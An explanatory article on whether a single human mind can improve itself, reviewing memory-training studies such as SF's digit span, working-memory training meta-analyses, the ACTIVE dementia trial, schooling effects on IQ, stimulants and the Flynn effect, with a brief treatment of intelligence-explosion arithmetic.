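# Can a single human mind improve itself, or only institutions, tools and shared knowledge?

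## What it means for a mind to improve itself

Self-improvement, for a mind, is a change it makes in what it can do. People learn languages, practise arithmetic, write things down and build machines that calculate for them. All of these are called self-improvement, although they work in quite different ways. Philosophers and artificial intelligence researchers became interested in the subject because some kinds of improvement might make further improvement easier, so that a mind would improve faster and faster. Whether humans do this, individually or only together, is an open question.

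An engineer today can calculate the load on a bridge cable before anyone makes the cable. A Roman engineer could build a very good bridge but had no way to do that calculation. The two have much the same brain, so it isn't obvious that the enormous improvement in engineering over two thousand years was an improvement in the mind.

Fossils show that the human brain reached its present size and shape long before anyone could write. *The evolution of modern human brain shape* used CT scans to reconstruct the inside of the braincase in 20 *Homo sapiens* fossils. Brain size was already within the present-day range 300,000 years ago, but the rounded shape reached today's range later, between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. A review, *From fossils to mind*, counts only fossils younger than 35,000 years as modern in shape. These findings are limited to size and shape because skulls preserve very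 little information about the brain's wiring.

Ancient DNA makes the claim that nothing about the brain has changed since the first farmers look too strong. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) analysed DNA from 15,836 ancient people of Europe and the Near East, looking for variants that grew steadily more or less common beyond what migration and chance would produce. One of their measures, which adds up the many variants of small effect that go with higher intelligence-test scores today, rose by 0.74 standard deviations over ten millennia. The corresponding measure for brain volume showed no trend. Most of the rise came before about 2,000 years ago, so Roman and modern engineers would be roughly level on this measure. The rise is also hard to translate into ability, because the unit is the spread of the genetic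 predictor, which accounts for only part of the difference in people's scores, and there are no Neolithic test scores to compare it with. The same variants overlap heavily with ones that lower the risk factors for diabetes, so selection may have been working on something other than thinking.

### Four things that go by the same name

Suppose a person tries to multiply 347 by 68 in their head. The obvious way is to take 347 × 60, which is 20,820, then 347 × 8, which is 2,776, and add the two to get 23,596. No single step is hard, but the person has to remember 20,820 while working out 2,776, and many people forget a digit.

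Since 68 is 70 − 2, the person can find 347 × 68 by working out 347 × 70 = 24,290 and subtracting 694, which is easy to calculate when it is needed. This trick becomes quick with practice. Mastering it is **learning**, because the person has gained a fact and a skill, meaning an ability at one particular kind of task. The trick works well for numbers close to a round one, but it saves little on 347 × 65 and doesn't help with unrelated tasks such as chess.

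With pen and paper, a patient person can multiply two ten-digit numbers, which hardly anyone can do unaided. Long multiplication splits the problem into a hundred small products, and each step needs only one product of two digits and perhaps a carried digit. Everything else is on the page. Paper and the written method together form a **cognitive tool**, meaning a notation, method or device that lets people do mental work they would otherwise do badly or not at all. *Cognitive Artifacts* (2019), a short article that takes its title from a term of the cognitive scientist Donald Norman, counts written language, maps, graphs and Arabic numerals among such tools, and points out that people can absorb many of them into their own thinking. The trick with 70, for example, relies on decimal notation even when nothing is written down. The border between learning and tools is therefore blurry, but a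 rough test is to take the object away and see whether the person can still perform as well.

Without the paper or the trick, a person would have to hold more digits in mind at once to multiply much larger numbers. That would be a gain in **capacity**, which is what a mind can do across many tasks, including new ones. Neither the trick nor the paper provides this gain, which should also make other things easier, such as following a long sentence or comparing several plans.

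The remaining sense is a gain in **the ability to improve further**. Suppose the person learns some algebra and sees that the arithmetic trick is one case of a(b − c) = ab − ac. They can now make up their own tricks, so learning algebra has sped up their later learning. This soon stops, however, because better arithmetic tricks don't lead to better algebra. Full recursive self-improvement requires a gain in an ability to help increase that same ability again, as when a larger memory lets its owner discover how to enlarge memory further. In *The Singularity*, a paper mainly about machines, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) describes this more generally, calling a capacity self-amplifying if increases in it bring proportionate or greater increases in the ability to create systems that have it.

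A mind improves itself, in the sense used here, when some of what it gains makes it better at improving. A pianist who improves by the same amount every year doesn't meet this definition, because the pianist's rate of learning hasn't changed. If the pianist also picks up new pieces more quickly than before, some of the gain has increased the ability to learn, and we can ask how large that increase is.

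### Telling capacity from skill

Skill is easy to measure by giving someone a task and recording their errors and time. Capacity can't be observed directly, so psychologists infer it from performance on several tasks that have little in common. Evidence that capacity has improved therefore depends heavily on **transfer**, which is improvement on tasks that a person did not practise. Transfer is near when the tasks are similar to the practised one, as when practice at multiplying makes someone better at dividing, and far when they are dissimilar, as it would be if the same practice made them better at logic puzzles. To test for transfer, researchers train one group, give a comparison group some other activity, and test both before and after on tasks that neither group has practised.

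The mental multiplier fails because of the limits of **working memory**, which holds a small amount of information for a short time while a person uses it. According to *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*, its contents last some 15 to 20 seconds unless the person rehearses them. The psychologists Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch modeled it as one part for sounds, one for images, and a "central executive" that directs the work. Examiners usually measure it with a span test, in which they read out a list of digits and the subject repeats them, sometimes backwards or with a small sum to solve between items. George Miller estimated the limit at seven items, give or take two, and Nelson Cowan later revised it to four, give or take one.

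Those figures count chunks, and a chunk is whatever the person treats as a single unit. The digits 1, 4, 9, 2 are four chunks to a small child but one to someone who recognises the date. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* notes that the capacity researchers measure is not a fixed number, and that they still disagree about what sets the limit. One account is that memory has a few discrete slots, so anything beyond about four items is lost. The other is that any number of items can share one pool of resources, but each additional item makes the memory of the others less precise. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* reports growing agreement that attention is the limited resource, but continuing dispute over how to define and measure it. Chunking also means that a person who doubles their digit span may have learned to group digits without increasing their underlying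 capacity. Testing them again with letters or shapes would help to show whether that capacity had grown.

Reasoning raises a similar difficulty. In 1943 the psychologist Raymond Cattell divided intelligence into **fluid intelligence**, which is reasoning about new problems, and **crystallized intelligence**, which is the use of knowledge already learned. Reciting the times table uses crystallized intelligence, while working out the trick with 70 for the first time uses mostly fluid intelligence. Vocabulary and general-knowledge tests measure crystallized intelligence. A standard measure of fluid intelligence is Raven's Progressive Matrices, a set of 60 multiple-choice puzzles in which the subject picks the piece that completes a pattern. Fluid intelligence is closer to capacity, but people can get used to pattern puzzles, so a higher score on the matrices is weak evidence of a stronger mind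 unless performance on other unfamiliar tasks also improves.

### The arithmetic of compounding

Suppose the first round of improvement yields a gain *g*, in whatever units, and each later round yields *r* times the gain of the round before. After *n* rounds the total is

g + gr + gr² + … + grⁿ⁻¹ = g(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r), for any *r* other than 1.

If *r* is below 1, rⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches g/(1 − r). With g = 5 and r = 0.5, the gains are 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on, and they never add up to more than 10. If *r* is exactly 1, every round adds another 5, so the total grows without limit. If *r* is above 1, each gain is larger than the last.

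| Total gain when g = 5 | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | 9.7 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| r = 0.9 | 20.5 | 32.6 | 50.0 |
| r = 1 | 25 | 50 | 500 |
| r = 1.1 | 30.5 | 79.7 | about 689,000 |

Chalmers uses the r = 0.5 case to show how an intelligence explosion could fail to happen. A 10% increase in intelligence yields only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. If each percentage applies to the level already reached, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. This outcome is ruled out by what he calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He considers this thesis the most promising target for opponents.

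A physical process shows the same threshold. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in 1942. As the team drew out the control rod in steps, the neutron level rose and then flattened off, each time at a higher value. When *k*, the average number of new neutrons produced by each neutron, reached 1.0006, the level kept climbing, doubling every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down. Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, says he offers this as an illustration, not an argument by analogy. He also sketches why thinking might stay below the threshold. If good ideas get rapidly scarcer, an amount of work *w* may return only log(*w*). Using the natural logarithm, 1,000 units of work return 6.908. Adding that to the original work raises the next return only to 6.915, and further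 rounds hardly change it.

The formula assumes that *r* stays constant, but real gains might shrink in some other pattern. If the rounds brought gains of 5, 5/2, 5/3, 5/4 and so on, the gains would keep shrinking, but the total would still pass any ceiling, though very slowly. So diminishing returns alone don't prove that there is a maximum. The choice of units also matters. Chalmers concedes that an explosion on one scale of intelligence will not be one on another, such as a logarithmic scale. The formula also leaves out time. If a round takes ten years, an adult gets perhaps five of them, and the table's first column shows that an *r* of 0.9 and an *r* of 1.1 don't look dramatically different over five rounds, so a human life may be too short to tell whether a process has a ceiling.

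### Two comparisons, and a copy that would make them exact

A modern engineer may outdo an ancient one because of differences in the engineers themselves or in what surrounds them, including notation, instruments, teachers and other people's results. Two comparisons can separate these causes. In the first, half of a group of people with equal scores on tests of capacity get paper or a course in algebra, and any gap that opens up comes from the tools. In the second, different people all get the same schooling and the same library, and the gap that remains reflects the individuals.

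The two engineers are a historical example of the comparison with different tools, but a crude one, because schooling changes the brain and brains that matched at birth no longer match at thirty. Any classroom gives a crude version of the comparison with different brains, since pupils with the same textbook learn different amounts. These differences show only that capacity matters, not that anyone can increase their own. The two comparisons are also unlikely to divide the credit neatly between brains and tools, because a task like long multiplication needs both paper and a mind that can remember a carried digit.

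An **emulation** (also called an upload), a working computer copy of a particular person's brain, would make both comparisons exact, though nobody has yet made one of a human being. One could give a tool to one copy and withhold it from another, or alter one copy's working memory without changing its library. An emulation could also run faster than a brain. At 1,000 times normal speed, it would live through 1,000 years of **subjective time**, or time as the mind itself experiences it, in one calendar year. Chalmers does not count speed by itself as intelligence, and the table shows why the distinction matters. At ten subjective years a round, that calendar year holds 100 rounds, yet with r = 0.5 the total still stops at 10.

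### Who holds what

The writer Ted Chiang argues that civilisations improve themselves recursively and individuals do not. Yudkowsky thinks the obstacle is that people have never been able to turn their discoveries into larger brains, faster neurons or better low-level algorithms. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and the psychologist Michael Muthukrishna attribute the improvement to a "collective brain", a whole population that produces and stores ideas. Supporters of cognitive training think that practice can raise an individual's capacity itself. Chalmers thinks that people may well enhance their brains by genetic, surgical or other means, but suspects this will be at best a first stage as long as a biological core remains. People also disagree about very long lives. Some expect a mind to lose its flexibility or its sanity after some centuries, while others see no reason why it should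 if its hardware stays sound.

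## How far training and schooling can raise one person's abilities

An undergraduate known as SF could repeat 7 digits, an ordinary result, when he first came to a laboratory at Carnegie-Mellon University. *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (Ericsson, Chase and Faloon, 1980) reported that he could repeat 79 after more than 230 hours of practice. When the experimenters tested him on consonants instead, he could repeat about six.

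### Eighty digits and six letters

SF had average memory and intelligence for a college student. *Skilled Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1980) reports that he practiced for about an hour a day, two to five days a week, for over two years. An experimenter read random digits at one per second, and SF repeated them in order. The next list was one digit longer after a correct answer and one digit shorter after a mistake. SF also told the experimenters what he had been thinking, so they have a good record of his method.

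For the first four days SF mostly repeated the sounds of the digits to himself, as nearly everyone does, and on the fourth day he said he had reached his limit. On the fifth day the number of digits he could recall jumped by four standard deviations. SF was a good long-distance runner, and he had begun to hear the digits as running times, so that 3492 became 3:49.2, close to the world record for the mile. He later used ages and dates for groups of digits that couldn't be running times, remembering 893, for example, as a very old man of 89.3.

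This method turns four digits into one chunk, but it can't explain a span of 79. If SF could hold seven items and each was a group of four digits, he should have stopped at 28. Chase and Ericsson (1979), in *Mnemonic System for Digit Span*, call the missing part a retrieval structure, which is a plan, made before hearing the list, for dividing it up. Early on, SF planned for up to three groups of three or four digits, plus a last few digits that he repeated to himself. At recall he went through the planned places in order, and each brought back the running time he had put there.

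His progress stalled at about 18 digits, because he couldn't keep more than three or four groups in the right order. He then combined the groups into larger ones, such as a pair of fours followed by a pair of threes, and his span rose again until the larger groups had more than four members each. He split them and added another level of grouping. His speech reflected this grouping, as he paused between groups and dropped his voice at the end of a larger one. When the experimenters gave him one group and asked for its neighbour, he took 4.4 seconds on average if both belonged to the same larger group and 10 seconds if they didn't.

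After two years, SF was storing the digits in long-term memory. He could recall over 90% of the digits he had heard in an hour's session, up from almost none at the start of the experiment. The skill was useless for letters because he had thousands of facts about running times to attach digits to, but no similar facts about strings of consonants. Even with digits, the old limits still applied. He never made a code for more than five digits, and he never combined more than four of these codes into a larger group after five gave him trouble. Chase and Ericsson concluded that his short-term memory had the same capacity as before, about three or four units.

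They also tested two other people, and the results help to show that SF's gains came from his method. They taught his system to another runner, who after about 75 hours was ahead of where SF had been at the same stage. The other person, a woman, invented her own codes from dates and times, so that 9365342 was 3:42 in the afternoon of September 3, 1965. Her codes were as elaborate as SF's, but she made up her groups as she went along and had no plan for organizing them. She got stuck at about 18 digits and eventually quit.

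Other feats of memory seem to work the same way. Chao Lu set a world record by reciting 67,890 decimals of pi, yet *Superior Self-Paced Memorization of Digits in Spite of a Normal Digit Span*, by Hu, Ericsson and colleagues, reports that his digit span was normal. Ordinary people can also learn memory techniques. Scientific American's *Don't Forget* describes an experiment in which volunteers who practised one improved greatly at memory tasks, while an untrained group and a group practising a different kind of task did not. Scans showed no change in the structure of the volunteers' brains, but the patterns of connection between regions became more like those of memory champions. One would expect such a change from a new skill as well as from a new capacity.

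SF was one man who found a clever trick. Most people who practise don't find one, but perhaps plainer practice would strengthen the underlying memory. Norris, Hall and Gathercole (2019), in *Can short-term memory be trained?*, tested this on 80 adults, divided at random into four groups of 20. Over 20 sessions, one group practised remembering digits shown on a screen. The others practised remembering the order in which circles lit up, practised spotting colour changes, or did nothing. The digit group's span rose by 18%, far less than SF's. The gain did not clearly extend to letters, or even to digits read aloud.

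The letter result is not conclusive. The digit group improved more on letters than the circle group, but the difference did not meet the strict statistical threshold used for so many comparisons, and 20 people per group is too few to rule out a moderate benefit. Practice on the colour task did transfer. People who practised it went from arrays of about 8 squares to about 15, and they also became better at noticing when a line had changed direction. Norris and colleagues suggest that people already have established routines for remembering a list of digits, so practice only tunes them to the details of one task. Detecting changes in a crowded display is unfamiliar, so people have to build a new routine, which they can then use for a similar task. On this account, transfer depends on what two tasks share, and it should be weak between a memory game and algebra.

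### Training working memory to raise intelligence

People who score well on tests of working memory tend to score well on tests of fluid intelligence, so researchers hoped that exercising working memory would make people better at reasoning. In the **n-back** task, a popular exercise, a person watches a stream of items and says whether each one matches the item shown *n* steps earlier. In 2008 the psychologist Susanne Jaeggi and her colleagues reported that practising it raised scores on tests of fluid intelligence. Many laboratories then tried the same training, with mixed results.

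Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016), in *Working Memory Training Does Not Improve Performance on Measures of Intelligence*, combined 87 publications containing 145 comparisons between a trained group and a control group. The field usually measures the benefit of training with Hedges' *g*, the difference between the groups' average results divided by the spread of individual scores. On an IQ scale, where one standard deviation is 15 points, a *g* of 0.1 is 1.5 points. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* reports that the meta-analysis found a benefit of about 0.8 on the trained tasks and ones very like them, about 0.3 on other tests of working memory, and under 0.1 on average for reasoning, verbal ability, reading and arithmetic.

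Much of the disagreement is about control groups. People tend to do better when they take a test again, and a comparison group allows for this. But if its members simply stay at home, the comparison is still unfair, because the trained group has spent hours with the researchers, expects to improve and may try harder. An active control group does some other activity that takes as much time and looks as promising. *Working memory training in healthy young adults* reports the 2016 figures for both kinds of comparison. For nonverbal reasoning in adults, the benefit was 0.20 in studies with untreated controls and 0.10 in studies with active controls. For n-back training, it was 0.26 and 0.15. Other differences between the studies could account for some of the gap, but we would expect a fall of roughly half if expectation and effort produced much of the benefit measured against untreated controls.

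The remaining estimates, 0.10 and 0.15, are small and may well be too high. The five largest effects behind them came from studies with fewer than 20 people per group and a single test of reasoning. In four of those five, the control group's scores fell for no apparent reason, and by more than the trained group's scores rose. If the trained group gains two points and the controls lose three, the study reports a benefit of five points, though the trained group improved by only two. Similarly, in the experiment by Norris and colleagues, people who practised the colour task seemed to improve at remembering sequences of circles compared with people who did nothing. The trained group had gained about 41 points, while the untrained group had lost about 31.

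Sala and colleagues (2019) carried out a meta-analysis of meta-analyses covering children, adults and older people. *There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer* (2024), which warns coaches against buying brain training for athletes, concludes from their work that psychology offers no support for claims of far transfer.

The training may have been too short. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* notes that ten or twelve hours of practice would hardly change something as broad and stable as fluid intelligence, so the meta-analyses can't exclude a benefit from a thousand hours. But SF had practised for three months when the experimenters switched him from digits to letters, and his span on letters was no better than anyone else's.

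Gains from cognitive training can last for years and still be narrow. *Extended Long‐Term Effects of Cognitive and Aerobic Training on Cognitive Function* (2026) followed up patients with exhaustion disorder, an illness caused by prolonged stress, about four and a half years after the start of a randomised trial. Those who had done cognitive training were still ahead of the controls by 0.77 standard deviations on the task they had practised and by 0.68 on episodic memory, the memory for particular events and material. The memory difference is much larger than most studies of healthy adults would suggest. On reasoning the difference was 0.15, with a margin of error from −0.39 to 0.69, which is consistent with either a useful gain or none. It is also unclear how much of the memory result would carry over to healthy people, since patients who have lost some ability to an illness have something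 to recover.

### Older adults and the risk of dementia

The largest trial of cognitive training, ACTIVE (Advanced Cognitive Training for Independent and Vital Elderly), began in 1998 in six American cities and enrolled 2,802 people aged 65 or over. It randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. The memory group learned mnemonic strategies, the reasoning group practised finding the pattern in a series, and the speed group practised identifying objects that appeared on a computer screen for shorter and shorter times. Each of these groups had up to ten sessions of about an hour over five or six weeks. The fourth group had no contact with trainers. Some randomly chosen participants who had completed at least eight sessions also received up to four booster sessions about a year after the start and up to four more about three years after.

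Immediately after training, 87% of the speed group, 74% of the reasoning group and 26% of the memory group had reliably improved at the kind of task they practised. Ten years later, the speed and reasoning groups were still ahead of the controls in their own areas, but the memory group was not, according to the summary in *Impact of cognitive training on claims-based diagnosed dementia over 20 years* (Coe, Miller and colleagues, 2026). Such lasting gains are remarkable for so little practice. They were in the abilities each group had practised, as one would expect if the training taught skills.

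At ten years, the trained groups did report a broader benefit, which was less difficulty with daily tasks such as managing money and preparing meals. But the control group had received no attention, and people who remember being trained may rate themselves more generously. *Does Dosage Drive Durability?* (2026) points out that this advantage appeared only between the fifth and tenth years, when the control group was presumably declining.

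The speed group also seemed to develop less dementia. *Effects of Computerized Cognitive Training on Vesicular Acetylcholine Transporter Levels* (2025) reports a reduction of 29% to 48% over ten years, depending on how many hours people had trained. Those figures came from a formula that combined interviews and test results. For a measure that didn't depend on the trial's own tests, Coe and colleagues checked the records of Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people, to see which of 2,021 of the participants had been diagnosed with dementia by the end of 2019.

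They report hazard ratios. A hazard ratio of 0.75 means that, at any given time, people in the trained group who had not yet been diagnosed were being diagnosed at three-quarters of the control group's rate. The ranges in brackets show the margin of error, and a range that includes 1 is compatible with no effect.

| Training | Whole group | With boosters | Eligible for boosters, but not given them |
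|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.87 (0.72–1.05) | 0.75 (0.59–0.95) | 1.01 (0.81–1.27) |
| Memory | 0.85 (0.70–1.02) | 0.86 (0.68–1.07) | 0.84 (0.66–1.06) |
| Reasoning | 0.88 (0.73–1.07) | 0.83 (0.66–1.04) | 0.96 (0.76–1.21) |

Only speed training with boosters stands out. About 40% of that group eventually received a diagnosis, against 49% of the controls. People who finish their training and return for more may be healthier or more diligent to begin with. But the people in the last column had been just as diligent, and those given speed training did no better than the controls. The fairest comparison in the study is between these two sets of speed trainees, because they were assigned at random. It gives a hazard ratio of 0.81, with a range from 0.66 to 1.00, which is on the border of significance.

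There are other reasons for caution. When each group is analyzed as a whole, the three kinds of training have almost identical ratios and none is significant, so the case for speed training rests on a subgroup. The public plan for the analysis didn't mention boosters, although they had been part of the trial's design from the beginning. The researchers say they left them out by accident. One of them, Karlene Ball, owns stock in the company that sells the speed training. The result could still be right, but a second trial would be very useful.

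Johns Hopkins Medicine's announcement *Cognitive Speed Training Linked to Lower Dementia Incidence Up To 20 Years* (2026) refers to lower incidence, while NIH's *Cognitive speed training over weeks may delay the diagnosis of dementia* refers only to diagnosis, which insurance records can show. A diagnosis usually comes when somebody notices that a person is no longer coping. If training does delay diagnosis, it could do so by slowing the disease or by giving people habits of attention that hide its effects for longer.

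The person's capacity doesn't rise above where it started in either case. A woman who develops dementia at 85 instead of 82 gains three good years, and at 84 she may think far better than she otherwise would have, but she still doesn't think better than she did at 60. We can therefore learn a lot from the trial about how much practice can protect a person's abilities, but very little about whether a healthy mind can exceed its previous best.

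Newer trials in older people have mostly found modest benefits of this protective kind. In *Does Dosage Drive Durability?*, people with mild cognitive disorder trained for either 10 or 20 hours. Both groups improved on cognitive tests, but only the 20-hour group kept its gains in everyday functioning for six months. *A digital intervention to protect cognitive health in older adults* (2026) tested an online programme called Active Brains on thousands of people with some cognitive impairment, and compared them with thousands who didn't get it. In the control group, the share scoring low enough to count as having mild cognitive impairment fell from 62% to 48% over a year. Among people who had the programme and personal support, the share after a year was 44%. The programme may have helped a little, but a study without a control group would have overstated its effect several times over.

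### What a year of school does

Schooling provides the best evidence that experience can raise scores on intelligence tests. The main meta-analysis is by Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018). *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* reports that it included 142 estimates from 42 data sets, with over 600,000 people, and found that each extra year of education raises IQ by about 1 to 5 points.

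People with more schooling have higher IQs, but it is harder to show that the schooling is the cause, because children who do well on tests also tend to stay at school. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob used studies with three designs that try to get around this problem, and *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* (2024) gives the estimate from each.

The largest estimate, 5.23 IQ points for starting school a year earlier, comes from school entry dates. Where children must have turned six by a certain day to start school, those born just before and just after the cut-off are almost the same age, but the slightly older group has had an extra year of lessons. Age can't produce a sudden jump in scores at the cut-off, so a jump suggests an effect of school.

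Changes in schooling laws provide another natural experiment. When Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, many pupils who would otherwise have left stayed on, whatever their ability. Average IQ rose, according to *Students' intelligence test results after six and sixteen months of irregular schooling*. Across studies of this design, an extra year of basic education raises IQ by an average of 2.06 points.

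For higher education, researchers usually have no such accident to use, so they take people who had the same score on an earlier test and check whether those who went on to more education score higher later. The estimated gain is 1.20 points per additional year of education. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* argues that even this small figure may be too large, because the earlier test measures ability with some error.

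An invented example shows how the error creates a false gain. Suppose future university students have an average ability of 110 and everyone else an average of 95, and a fifth of the variation in scores within each group is luck. Take two people who both score 105. The future student scored below their group's average, so they were probably a little unlucky, and the best guess at their real ability is 110 − 0.8 × 5 = 106. The other person was probably lucky, and the best guess is 95 + 0.8 × 10 = 103. On another test years later, the graduate will score three points higher on average, even if university taught them nothing that the test measures. Over a three-year degree, that is one point a year, which would be most of the estimate.

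This objection doesn't apply to the effects of basic schooling, where entry dates and changes in the law assign schooling much as a lottery would. Genetic evidence also suggests that education raises intelligence. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* uses Mendelian randomisation, a method that treats the genetic variants people happen to inherit as a natural experiment. It estimates that each extra year of education raises intelligence by 0.16 standard deviations, or 2.4 IQ points, and that intelligence in turn raises education by a similar amount. The method assumes that the variants connected with education affect intelligence only through education, a strong assumption for two traits so closely related.

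The estimated gain of 1 to 5 points per year of schooling describes the effect of one extra year on people who already had several. The estimates don't show that the effects of all the years simply add up, so twelve years of school may not raise a score by 12 to 60 points. A school year also takes roughly a thousand hours, about a hundred times as long as a typical course of working-memory training, so school isn't obviously the more efficient way to raise a score.

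#### General ability or particular skills?

It is harder to tell whether school makes people more intelligent or better at the tasks on intelligence tests. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the factor behind this tendency *g*, for general ability (unrelated to Hedges' *g*). If school raised general ability, scores on all sorts of tests should rise together, with the largest gains on the tests that reflect *g* most strongly, whereas if it taught particular skills, the gains should be uneven.

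Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, examined whether education raises general ability or only particular skills. They studied 1,091 people who had taken an intelligence test at age 11 and took ten varied tests at 70. People with more education did better at 70 than their childhood scores would predict, but the pattern fitted direct effects on particular skills rather than a rise in general ability.

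The study is not an experiment, so some of those effects may reflect the kind of person who stays at school. The age-11 test was also imperfect, and errors in it would tend to make education look as if it raised general ability, for the reason given above. The study found no effect on general ability, so those errors can't explain its result.

Others think the line between skills and general ability is less sharp. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span*, a review, says that school's main purpose is to train crystallized abilities, but allows that it could also affect fluid ones. Pupils might learn better strategies for remembering and reasoning, they might get used to taking tests, or years of demanding mental work might change their developing brains. The last possibility is the most interesting for self-improvement because it would be a real gain in capacity. IQ scores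 alone can't show which of these happened, because familiarity with pattern puzzles also raises scores.

On present evidence, most of the gain probably consists of skills, though some of them are very widely useful. Almost every subject uses reading, for example, unlike SF's skill with digits. School may therefore raise many abilities without raising working memory or fluid reasoning very much. Longer schooling may also help explain why IQ scores rose from one generation to the next.

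### Stimulant drugs

Drugs are a more direct way to change the brain. Some healthy people take stimulants such as methylphenidate and amphetamine, which doctors prescribe for attention disorders, or modafinil, which they prescribe for excessive sleepiness. In well-rested healthy adults, experiments have generally found small benefits, more for attention and some kinds of memory than for difficult reasoning, and results vary considerably between tasks and people. The benefits are clearer in people who are short of sleep, but there the drug mainly restores their usual performance. Stimulants can also make people feel more capable or work harder without improving their answers. Unlike practice, a drug could in principle help with many tasks at once, so its effect is closer to a gain in capacity. But the effect ends when the drug wears off, and higher doses can worsen performance and carry health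 risks.

### Whether one gain makes the next one easier

In the compounding formula, *r* is the ratio of each gain to the one before it. With a drug taken on its own, nothing carries over, so the second pill has the same effect as the first, from the same starting point. A student might learn more while taking it and retain what they learned, but the compounding would then come from the learning.

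Working-memory training looked promising because working memory plays a part in nearly all learning. If practice enlarged it, the gains might compound. That would require far transfer, but the measured far-transfer benefit is less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and it is smaller in better studies. The booster sessions in ACTIVE don't show compounding either. They may have preserved or added to the benefit of the first sessions, but nobody has shown that an hour of training in the third year produced more improvement than an hour in the first.

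The case for school is much stronger. A child who can read learns history more easily, and one who knows arithmetic is ready for algebra. *Does higher education hone cognitive functioning and learning efficacy?* raises the possibility that universities also improve the ability to think and learn in general. The estimates of 5.23, 2.06 and 1.20 points come from different designs and populations, which may partly explain the decline. Treating them as successive gains would make *r* about 0.4 and then 0.6, but these values are unreliable because of those differences.

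The genetic estimates allow a rougher but more relevant calculation, because they describe a loop in which education raises intelligence and intelligence leads to more education. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* estimates that one standard deviation more education, or 3.6 years, raises intelligence by 0.57 standard deviations. If the effect of intelligence on education is also 0.57, each gain in intelligence leads to a further gain 0.57 × 0.57, or about 0.32, times as large. With this ratio, *r* = 0.32, an initial gain of 5 IQ points levels off at about 7.4. The true figure is probably lower, since estimates that cover a whole lifetime may already include some of this feedback, and people eventually leave school. For each gain to produce another of the same size (*r* = 1), with equal effects in both directions, each effect would have to be a full standard deviation.

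SF is an exception because his gains hardly slowed. After 18 months he had reached 70 digits, and Chase and Ericsson saw no sign of a ceiling. Within this one task his *r* was close to 1. His progress even fed back into his learning somewhat, since he became quicker at turning digits into running times and so had more time to memorize them. But being good at digits didn't make him better at inventing methods for anything else. The other runner stayed ahead of SF's learning curve because he didn't have to discover the system himself.

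## Whether individual minds grew stronger over the past century

Average scores on intelligence tests rose by about three IQ points a decade for most of the twentieth century. Psychologists call this the **Flynn effect**, after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. We would expect some increase because children were spending longer at school, and an extra year raises a pupil's score. But the rise is large enough to suggest that people today have much stronger minds than their great-grandparents had.

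### The size of the rise

Testers give each new IQ test to a large sample of the population and set the average result at 100, so this average can't show a change between generations. To measure one, researchers can give the same people an old test and a new one. If a group averages 100 on a test from 2000 and 106 on one from 1980, the population's average performance rose by six points in those twenty years. In 1984, Flynn used American results of this kind and found a rise of 13.8 points between 1932 and 1978, according to Giangrande (2021).

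Pietschnig and Voracek (2015), in *One Century of Global IQ Gains*, combined results from almost four million people in 31 countries between 1909 and 2013, and found that scores rose by about 30 points. Taken literally, the average person of 1909 would score about 70 today, which is low enough for a psychologist to consider a diagnosis of intellectual disability. But people in 1909 ran farms, railways and governments, so someone who scored 100 then can't have had the same mental abilities as someone who scores 70 now.

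The rise also varied by type of test. The table gives gains in IQ points per year. "Full-scale" means a test that averages several abilities.

| Type of test | Average over the whole period | Latest period |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid | 0.41 | 0.22 (1985–2013) |
| Full-scale | 0.28 | 0.23 (1976–2013) |
| Crystallized | 0.21 | 0.04 (1987–2011) |

The largest gains were in fluid reasoning, which is closer to mental capacity than crystallized knowledge is. Schools mostly teach knowledge, so if schooling were the whole cause, crystallized scores should have risen most. Pietschnig and Voracek accept that education contributed, but they don't think it can account for the fluid gains.

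### Falling scores in Norway

The table suggests that the rise has been slowing. However, Trahan and colleagues (2014) found a gain of 2.93 points a decade, with no sign of slowing, on two long-established families of tests, according to the encyclopedia article *Flynn effect*. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* cites one review that found falling scores in seven European countries, and a wider one that found them in 13 countries on four continents. The United States was still gaining 0.3 points a year up to 2014, according to Flynn and Michael Shayer, quoted in Conversable Economist's *The Flynn Effect (Rising IQ Scores Over Time) Reverses* (2019).

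Norway provides the best evidence about the causes, because its army tested nearly all young men. Reason's *People Are Getting Dumber* reports that the average score rose from 99.5 for men born in 1962 to 102.3 for those born in 1975, then fell to 99.4 for those born in 1989. Some researchers blamed the fall on genes. If low scorers have more children than high scorers and pass on some of the difference, each generation will score slightly lower on average.

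Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018), in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*, tested the genetic explanation for falling scores by comparing brothers. Full brothers inherit their genes from the same two parents, and later-born brothers don't, on average, inherit worse ones. If the genetic explanation were right, the average would fall because the mix of families was changing, but younger brothers would do no worse relative to their older brothers than before. Instead, scores within families fell by 0.33 points per birth year after 1975, almost the same as the 0.34 across families. During the earlier rise, scores had gained 0.20 points a year within families and 0.18 across them. The cause must therefore have changed over time and affected brothers differently.

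The close match depends on some statistical corrections. *Norwegian IQ scores are falling* (Bratsberg, 2019) reports that a simpler method also found a rise and a fall within families, though the fall was considerably smaller. The better method allowed for changes in how much birth order matters, for the luck behind very high and low scores, and for men with no score, who had become more common and tended to have low-scoring brothers. These corrections are reasonable, and even the simpler method's results are hard to reconcile with a purely genetic decline.

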